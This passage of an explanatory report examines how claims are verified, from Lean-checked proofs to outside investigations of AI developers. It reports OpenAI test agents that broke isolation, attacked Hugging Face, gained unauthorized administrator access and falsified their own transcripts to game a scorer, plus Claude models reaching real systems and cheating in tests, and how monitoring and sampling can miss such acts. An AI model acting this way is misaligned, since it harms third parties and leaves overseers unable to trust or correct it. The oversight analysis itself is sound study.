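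Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. Suppose a paper claims to prove the famous old conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but its code accidentally defines "prime" as "odd". The proof is then trivial, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number (100 = 1 + 99), and the kernel would correctly accept it. A reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" would think the conjecture had been proved.

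Among the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to settle Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had supplied the code alongside the papers without saying that it proved their main theorems, so a reader who assumed it did would have been responsible for the mistake.

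*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. The Lean versions of some supporting results require stronger conditions than the written versions, so they prove less. This need not threaten the main theorem, because the Lean proof is enough to establish it if its final statement is right. But the code doesn't verify every step in the written paper.

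An expert can usually compare statements quickly, but not always. The classification's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked its definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 groups that belong to none of the infinite families. He considers the proof's existence the strongest evidence that the statement is right. His reasoning holds for some errors. If the code described one sporadic group wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, so the claim that the list is complete would be false and unprovable. But the proof would not reveal a definition loose enough to let in extra groups, because a longer list is easier to prove complete.

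Reading 5,600 lines is still far less work than reading 15,000 pages, and people can do it, but they often haven't. By October 10, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that many of the tests had still not been done, though he had no reason to expect failures. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that rushing to formalize everything, if done badly, would probably do lasting damage.

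### Bad mortgages in good packages

Checking some claims appears to be as hopeless as finding the answer from scratch. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2010) describes such a case in finance. A bank that sells mortgages knows more about them than its buyers do, and the paper argues that derivatives, securities whose payments depend on other assets, can make this problem worse. Economists had argued that derivatives reduce it, because the bank can pool many mortgages and sell the part whose value depends least on its private knowledge.

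*Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, from CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton, describes a hypothetical bank that builds 1,000 derivatives from 1,000 classes of mortgages. Each derivative contains 30 classes and pays in full unless at least 10 of them fail. The bank knows which 50 classes are "lemons" that will fail, and for simplicity the other 950 never do. If the bank mixes the classes at random, a derivative contains 1.5 lemons on average and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of containing 10 or more. But the bank can secretly put 10 lemons into each of ten derivatives, all of which will then fail.

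The buyers can see which classes are in each derivative but not which classes are lemons. Every derivative still has 30 classes, and the bank can make every class appear equally often, so the buyers learn nothing from simple counts. They would have to look for a group of derivatives that share suspiciously many classes. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten derivatives from 1,000, and a computer checking a billion a second would need more than eight million years to try them all.

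Mathematicians picture this as a graph, with a dot for each class, a dot for each derivative, and a line joining each derivative to every class it contains. The lemons and the tampered derivatives form a patch with unusually many lines, called a planted dense subgraph. Some methods can find a large or dense patch without trying every group. The argument assumes that no feasible method can find the patch if the bank keeps it small and sparse enough. This must be true for typical graphs, because the bank hides its patch in an otherwise random arrangement. CITP's description of the problem as "NP-complete" is a weaker claim, since it concerns only the hardest cases.

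The bank could prove its own fraud with a list of the 50 lemons and the ten derivatives, which anyone could check in minutes. But Arora and colleagues saw no practical way for an honest bank to prove that no such patch exists. Buyers who understand this may pay less for every derivative, including those from honest banks.

Buyers could instead insist on a kind of derivative that is easier to trust, such as the one David Zuckerman proposed in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (2010). If the bank must spread the classes according to certain mathematical patterns, it gains little from choosing where the lemons go. Buyers then only have to check the pattern instead of searching for tampering.

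### Where the assumption stands in 2026

Nobody has proved the assumption, and AI has recently disproved others like it. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that in October 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about the minimum time computers need to solve certain logic problems.

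The assumption about dense subgraphs has survived so far. It is closely related to the better-known planted clique conjecture. A clique is a group of dots that are all connected to each other. In a graph of a million dots where each pair is connected with probability one half, a clique of more than 40 dots rarely occurs by chance. If a clique of about 1,000 dots, the square root of a million, is added, fast methods can find it. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) improved those methods in September but still treats much smaller cliques as hard to detect. *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026) cites work showing that, in certain ranges, finding a planted dense subgraph is at least as hard as finding a planted clique.

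Researchers still rely on the conjecture. In November, *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) based an encryption scheme on it and a second assumption. Judging by their titles, none of the 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI released in October concerns either problem.

However, the supporting evidence has weakened somewhat. Researchers often use a general rule, the low-degree conjecture, to predict which problems of this type are hard, but *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (2026) cites a 2026 paper showing that a version of the conjecture is false. A fast method for finding planted dense subgraphs would be bad for some cryptographers, but it would give buyers of derivatives a check that they now lack.

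### Calculations and events

Buyers still could not use such a method to determine whether a given mortgage is bad. That depends on whether the family keeps paying, which cannot be computed from the bank's files.

Claims about calculations can often come with certificates because everything needed to check them fits in a file, which usually isn't true of claims about what happened in the world. Suppose the subsidiary that stores copper pipe at 600 sites sends its parent a Lean proof that it has 40,000 lengths. The proof can show that the 600 site counts add up to 40,000. If a foreman invented one of the counts, the proof is still valid but the total is wrong, and somebody has to visit the site to find out.

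Cryptography helps a little in verifying claims about events. A digital signature can show that the holder of a particular key approved a document, but not that the document is true. Proof of liabilities at crypto exchanges works because it connects a calculation to something each customer already knows.

Most organizations' reports mix claims that a computer can check with claims that it can't, and a principal could separate the two. An organization run by AI agents could supply certificates for its arithmetic and some of its software with little effort. Its verifiers would then have more time to check deliveries, bank balances and missing records, where a certificate can't replace outside evidence.

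OpenAI's release also contained both checkable claims and claims that depend on the company's records. Anyone with a large enough computer can check the Lean proofs. OpenAI also said that the model attempted about 4,000 problems and used three hours of computing for an average result, but outsiders can't check this from the proofs. A Lean proof would pass just the same if a person had supplied the key idea or the model had needed a thousand attempts. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. An outsider would need OpenAI's own records to check how the others were produced.

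## The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents

Two months before OpenAI published its mathematical manuscripts, it let three outsiders examine some of its internal records, because its AI agents had attacked another company. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, and each was supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate with one another, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

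Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about the breach until about a week after it happened. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. On July 20 it found evidence that its own agents were responsible. The agents' transcripts, which record their actions and written reasoning, contained plenty of evidence, but OpenAI's monitoring had not alerted the researchers running the test.

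### What OpenAI let the investigators examine

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their work. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them computing credits, and they used about $400,000 worth. They worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They had to ask for data because they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI had deactivated the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, so the investigators could not run it. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

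OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, although nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mainly about which models took part, what the agents did and why, how they collaborated, and whether they hid their actions. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, how far the agents had broken into its own systems, whether similar incidents had happened, and how training had produced the behavior.

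Unlike financial auditors, Wijk and colleagues gave no overall opinion, so they could answer their seven questions despite the excluded subjects. They listed the exclusions clearly, but someone who hears only that outsiders investigated the attack could easily assume the investigation covered all of it.

The investigation also did not verify OpenAI's account. OpenAI published its technical report on the same day, August 26, and wrote that the outside assessment had informed its analysis. But Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope.

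### Testing whether the data was complete

OpenAI supplied more data as the investigation went on:

| Visit | Agent transcripts | Entries from the main message board | Estimated share of the relevant activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29 to 31 | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | Unknown |
| August 5 and 6 | About 285 | 1.2 million | Roughly 30% |
| August 15 and 16 | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A bit over 90% |

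Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. Put together, they made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out what was missing, the investigators needed a second list to compare against the transcripts, as auditors do when they look for hidden debts. They used the message board. An agent had written each message, so if the investigators had no transcript for that agent, one was missing.

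During the second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could trace only three of those 15 to an author in their transcripts. OpenAI found six with a more thorough search. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced 25% of them, a figure that was probably a slight underestimate.

Wijk and colleagues had offered in early August to finish with the data they had if they could describe its gaps, and OpenAI had accepted. After the test showed how large the gaps were, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it used a simple search for every agent that had interacted with the main message board. The investigators' freedom to describe the gaps probably helped, because without the new transcripts they would have had to report that they had seen less than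 a third of the activity.

The investigators then traced a new sample of 100 messages. They found the exact action that had produced 93 of them and identified an agent in their dataset as the likely source of another six. They could not trace the last one. Most of the transcripts had small gaps, so the investigators could sometimes identify a message's author but not the moment of writing. They concluded that their dataset included the agents behind well over 95% of the messages, and a bit over 90% of the activity itself. With a sample of 100, the true share of messages traceable to an exact action is probably between 86% and 97%.

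This test cannot detect agents that never used the main board. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents also communicated elsewhere, and judged from the transcripts that this was a small minority of the traffic. But most of those transcripts came from agents that OpenAI selected because they used the main board, so a separate group with its own channel could be missing from both lists.

The messages may also be incomplete. By July 19, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board, which probably let them delete messages. OpenAI copied the board on July 20. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board. But they had no transcripts from the days when agents were most able to alter it.

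### Sixty-five thousand hours of reading

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a transcript has one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute needs 50 hours to get through it. For 1,300 transcripts, that is

1,300 × 50 = 65,000 hours

or more than 30 years of full-time work. The real figure was higher, since many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. Three people working 12 hours a day for six days have 216 hours between them, enough to read four transcripts of one million tokens.

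The investigators therefore had AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. By the third visit, OpenAI let them process 400 million tokens a minute, or 1.3 billion in just over three minutes. The investigators ran 12 searches across the full set of transcripts, each for a different kind of behavior, and had other agents analyze the results.

The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which people then had to read. At three minutes a page, reading 1,000 pages takes 50 hours, as long as reading a whole transcript. The investigators did not have time to make much use of the final results from three of the 12 searches.

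The investigators also describe the AI agents they used as often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while making an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. The model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated how concerning the behavior was.

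A second reader based on the same model is a weak check. If two readers each miss 20% of deceptive acts and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of the acts are missed by both. If they share the same blind spots, they miss the same 20%, and the second reader catches nothing that the first missed.

People can check what an AI reader finds much more easily than what it misses. In one search for agents that had considered alerting a human, the AI returned ten results, and the investigators judged three to six of them genuine. None of those agents had alerted anyone. A person can review ten results in an afternoon, but finding missed cases means reading transcripts that the AI did not flag. If people read 60 of these in full and found nothing, they could be about 95% confident that the AI had missed cases in fewer than 5% of the unflagged transcripts. Reading those 60 would take 3,000 hours,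 at 50 hours each.

An easier method would be to plant known examples and count how many the AI finds. This would measure its ordinary mistakes, but a deceptive model might report the planted examples and leave out real ones.

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the evidence, even though it was one of the models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but wrote that they were not confident they "would have detected it". They thought a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its mistakes, but considered a similar investigation without AI "completely infeasible" in the time they had.

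### When agents can alter their own records

About 7% of the transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified. The cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognize, but an earlier search for deception had missed them. The investigators learned of them only on the third visit. If the investigation had ended after the second, as it nearly did, the report would probably not have mentioned them.

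The 7% is a minimum, because a good enough falsification would look like an honest record. Wijk and colleagues argue that agents capable of undetectable changes would probably have made some intermediate attempts first, and they found no such attempts. This argument is reasonable for agents that were openly sharing their methods with one another over a few days, but it is weaker for the following week, when agents gained more control over OpenAI's systems and the investigators had no transcripts.

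The agents seem to have wanted to mislead the test's automated scorer, which they mistakenly believed would read their transcripts. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people. But people later relied on the same transcripts, so the agents' motive does not make the records more reliable. As at McKesson & Robbins, those under examination supplied some of the evidence.

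Records kept by another organization can help verify an account. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access on July 13, which matches the transcripts. This confirms when the attack ended, although the agents had also been inside Hugging Face's systems and could have reached its records too.

### The case that the investigation worked

The investigation changed what people believed about the attack. Early accounts, such as The Decoder's, said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* acknowledged that the publication had repeated the earlier version.

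Messages on the board show that the agents had the answers within hours of finding one another. This new account's evidence about their motives is weaker. An AI agent classified 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and concluded that about 60% joined mainly to learn about the scorer. The investigators did not have time to check those classifications carefully.

OpenAI also cooperated more than the original terms required. It had agreed to one two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, and nine of its researchers answered questions. It also repeated the completeness test on a larger sample and confirmed that its first selection had left out most of the activity.

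The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators had to estimate when each action took place. To test their method, they hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimated it from the others. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the actual time. They also compared 20 of their estimates with exact times from OpenAI, and the differences were at most a few minutes. They warn that estimates could still be off by hours where few times were known.

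Their report describes these limits at length and opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers can't see what OpenAI removed, but the investigators did tell them whether it mattered.

### The case that it would fail against a harder subject

These agents were unusually easy to investigate. They wrote about their cheating in mostly readable language and did much of their planning on one searchable message board. Agents trying to deceive people would presumably be less open. The investigators might then have had no second list to check the transcripts against, and an AI reader would have had fewer obvious signs to find. If the AI reader were also inclined to protect the agents, the investigators would have had little chance of noticing.

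The limits OpenAI set would also matter more. Platformer notes that, by OpenAI's own account, agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster between July 13 and July 19. That was arguably more alarming than the attack on Hugging Face, but it happened after the period the investigators could examine. OpenAI said it chose July 13 because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face, which is a sensible place to end a study of that attack but not of everything the agents did.

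The investigation also did not cover whether this was an isolated case. That question became important in September, when the public learned that OpenAI agents had run another message board, on a German wiki. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said it had refused to answer (Fortune, 2026). The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but the Commission would not say when. European Union law requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two.

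The investigators also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. They write that METR needs good working relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. This influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but a verifier who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

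Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, modeled on the board that investigates American plane crashes. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their argument that, as far as they know, everyone who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". OpenAI withheld some details to protect its intellectual property. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute responds to this kind of concern by arguing that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also have intellectual property to protect.

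Arnold and Llerena are right that a company should not decide which days of an incident outsiders may examine. A federal investigator could have demanded the transcripts from July 13 to 19 and asked about earlier incidents. The investigator would then have had even more to read, and would still have needed AI to read most of it. But they could have used another developer's model to avoid relying on one that had taken part in the attack.

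## Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR came to OpenAI after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. It has repeatedly reviewed the safety claims of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, since 2025. Anthropic supplied most of the detailed evidence in these reviews and had some control over what METR could publish.

### What a risk report claims

In a risk report, an AI developer argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three dangers: models might act against their developer's intentions (misalignment), automate research and development, or help people make chemical and biological weapons.

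Anthropic's rating of the misalignment risk depends on eight claims. Three of them are that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" (roughly, the ability to do harm without anyone noticing), that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if it had.

Suppose the chance of hidden misalignment is 5%, the chance that such a model could act unnoticed is 10%, and the chance that the safeguards then fail is 40%. The chance of a catastrophe by this route is

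0.05 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.2%

These numbers are invented, but they show why the claims are hard to check one at a time. Each estimate depends partly on how the model behaved in tests. If the model can recognize a test and behaves better during it, all three may be too low. If the true values were 20%, 30% and 70%, the product would be 4.2%, or 21 times as high. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

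A verifier would need Anthropic's test results, details of its training methods, and its monitoring logs to check such estimates. Outsiders can test a released model themselves and watch for incidents once the public is using it, but they can do neither with a model that only Anthropic's staff use.

### The pilot of October 2025

Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind as practice for possible obligations under its own safety policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible".

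METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with Anthropic that the risk was low. It explains that METR's staff read the report without redactions, along with a draft review by an internal Anthropic team and some sample test data. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement, and changed nothing. METR thought Anthropic's cuts to the public report were reasonable. The cuts were small, each was marked, and they mainly removed technical details that could help competitors.

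METR tried to avoid relying on a single source within the company. It gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm and then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one person, whose account broadly matched the company's. Separate questioning is a good way to expose a false answer, but one interview can't provide much assurance.

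One of Anthropic's answers turned out to be doubtful. Developers can look for bad intentions in the reasoning that a model writes as it works. But if training penalizes suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model to do this. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

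A follow-up question was therefore enough to correct what looks like an honest mistake, but Anthropic had to find the mistake itself. METR could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into newer models. It also did not expect its practices at the time to work against a developer trying to game the review.

### Right conclusions, weak evidence

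Anthropic wrote another report in February 2026 for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) in March, after again reading the unredacted text, including five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but did not, and METR reworded one minor point to reveal less. METR hoped that in future Anthropic would only be able to redact parts of a review, not veto it.

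METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the supporting arguments were weak. Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees. Three of them originally said that Opus 4.6, with better tools, could likely replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and two said it already could. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR could not tell how far the follow-up had pressured them. Anthropic had disclosed the original answers in another document about the model, but the risk report gave only the final count of 0 out of 16.

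METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all internal use of Claude Code, its programming agent, instead of 10%. If a monitor reads a random tenth of the sessions and catches every problem in them, a model that misbehaves in five sessions has a 41% chance of getting caught:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

If a tenth of sessions are monitored, the chance of catching a model at least once reaches 90% only when it misbehaves in 22 sessions. Such monitoring can therefore reveal a common problem but may easily miss a rare one, and a single act of sabotage might do serious harm.

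METR's confidence was based partly on evidence from outside Anthropic. It wrote that it would have been less sure of its conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. METR's own tests were less reassuring. METR caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 test runs, compared with five for the previous version, although it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way.

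In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted the conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Evidence from after Opus 4.6's release persuaded it, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as negative.

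A report can withhold a great deal without marking any redactions. Anthropic's February report on this risk had none for METR to assess, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests, and only summarized the results. METR saw some of this material but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

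In both spring reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models were safe enough, but its main finding was that Anthropic had not shown this. A principal who heard only about the agreement would have missed that finding. METR could reach its own view largely because Opus 4.6 was already in public use.

### Little access in October, much more in November

Anthropic's August report also covered unreleased models. On October 20, METR published its assessment of one part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback.

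Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk from misalignment had probably been low in July, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. A heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a commentator's newsletter (Mowshowitz, 2026), summarizes the review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. Anyone who remembers only that the risk is low would overestimate how well Anthropic could detect a higher risk.

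METR had much greater access for its assessment, published on November 5, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from August 12. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

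*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main published measurement combined scores from many tests:

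| Method | Current pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyze the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The overall judgment also drew on evidence available to METR but not to readers. That evidence matters because the published measurements alone are compatible with both almost no acceleration and nearly three times the old pace.

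On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared the August report with the fuller evidence. METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public report sounded more certain than the private version. As Brinsa recounts, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The public statement was defensible, but it left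 out how close the estimate was to 2, and outsiders learned this only because METR had read both versions. On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

### Evidence for METR, a verdict for everyone else

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the November assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by disclosing that the company redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its broadest conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

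An insider can therefore verify some claims that are practically unverifiable for the public. METR could compare Anthropic's statements with internal data and question the people who produced it. A reader of the assessment can only ask whether METR is competent and honest. In the two earlier reviews where METR assessed specific redactions, those redactions had little effect on what a reader could conclude. By November METR had seen far more, but the public could see less of the evidence it relied on.

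How much a reader learns from such a verdict depends on the evaluator. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's safety claim is false, and an evaluator then endorses it. If this evaluator endorses 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, the chance that the claim is false falls to

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 8%

If the evaluator endorses 80% of false claims, the chance falls only to 18%. Readers who never see the evidence have little basis for judging how often the evaluator endorses false claims.

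Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents, made a similar argument in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra accepts that outside scientists must trust evaluators not to lie, but wants those scientists to be able to judge the difficult scientific questions themselves. Publishing the evidence also makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. Cotra thinks much of the talk about verification is premature because AI companies' safety claims are too imprecise to cleanly confirm or refute. On this view, evaluators should mainly produce new evidence about the risk.

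In the November assessment, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Without access to the evidence, readers could not test a different interpretation. Access would have mattered little if METR had only copied down an unambiguous number.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is still serious. A detailed account of how a company sped up its research could help competitors do the same, which might increase the danger METR was measuring. But withholding the details also benefits Anthropic commercially, and the same reason could justify withholding almost anything informative about the subject. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa adds that METR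 recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

### The transcripts Anthropic had missed

An organization may also report incomplete information because its own searches are incomplete. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it.

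According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first looked for such cases by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic discovered that the search had left out a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. It scanned them and found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

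The fourth incident, a January break-in during a test, involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model that METR reviewed in March. In that review, METR took some comfort from the absence of major incidents in public use. The break-in does not contradict this, because it happened during a test, but METR would surely have wanted to know about it. Anthropic could not have told METR in March because it did not find out until August.

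Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending three minutes on each would have needed about 230 years of full-time work to read them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Finding all four again is a useful test, but four is a small number. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find four out of four about 5% of the time:

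0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05

The known incidents may also have been easier to find than others, since earlier searches had already caught them. All four came from tests built by the same outside partner. The result is good evidence that there were not many similar break-ins, but weaker evidence that there were not a few unusual ones, especially since Claude was reviewing the conduct of other Claude models.

Anthropic, not METR, noticed the missing transcripts, and did so because it had to put together a set for someone else. Similarly, OpenAI found gaps in its selection after outsiders asked where certain messages had come from. An outside request can therefore improve a company's own records before the verifier reads anything.

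### Six evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. In an essay quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), he proposed that they verify safety commitments, report incidents and examine both the company's finished models and how it trains them. He called this the key step in making any promise to slow AI development verifiable, and compared it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

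Anthropic announced the terms on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic could require narrow redactions to their reports but could not veto them. Anthropic compared the six staff to resident bank examiners. Jurkovic and colleagues had started their review before the announcement and did not have this level of access.

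The main advantage of working inside a company is that evaluators can come across evidence nobody selected for them. An evaluator who can read internal discussions may learn that a test failed, or that a model was in use months before the public heard of it, while one who receives a finished report can ask only about what it mentions or obviously omits. Evaluators inside the company can also notice changes that happen between reports, which matters if models improve twice as fast as before.

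Gyges answered the question in that article's title with "No" about a month before Anthropic announced the terms. Gyges argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be a real check. On independence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify many people in that position.

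METR accepts no compensation for these assessments, so it avoids a conflict of interest common among financial auditors, who are usually paid by the companies they audit. But it still depends on Anthropic for access, and friendships can influence unpaid reviewers too.

Part of the objection about staff is that METR has far too few hours to read what Anthropic's models produce. Two and a half people working 40 hours a week for eleven weeks have 1,100 hours in total, and six people have about 12,000 hours a year. METR therefore has to sample, concentrate on a few questions, or rely on AI to do the reading.

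METR's record makes Gyges' answer seem too strong. METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in the spring, and in November it reported that the company might already have crossed a threshold that, according to Anthropic's public report, it had not quite reached. METR also told readers how much Anthropic had redacted, which an evaluator that wanted only to please the company could have left vague.

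The objection about authority is harder to answer. The October terms removed Anthropic's veto, but the company offered the access voluntarily and could presumably end it. A bank cannot end its examiners' access, and their regulator can order it to change its practices. METR can publish its findings, subject to Anthropic's redactions, but it depends on somebody with more power to act on them.

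## What the cases share and where they differ

METR took about two months to state publicly that Anthropic's August report could not rule out misalignment. The equivalent statement for English councils took more than five years. The table compares the nine cases, using a short name for each of the four candidate signs. "Volume" means there are more reports than the verifier can check, and "access" means the evidence comes only through the reporter. "Ability" means the verifier lacks the skill, and "anchors" means few physical facts are left to compare with the reports.

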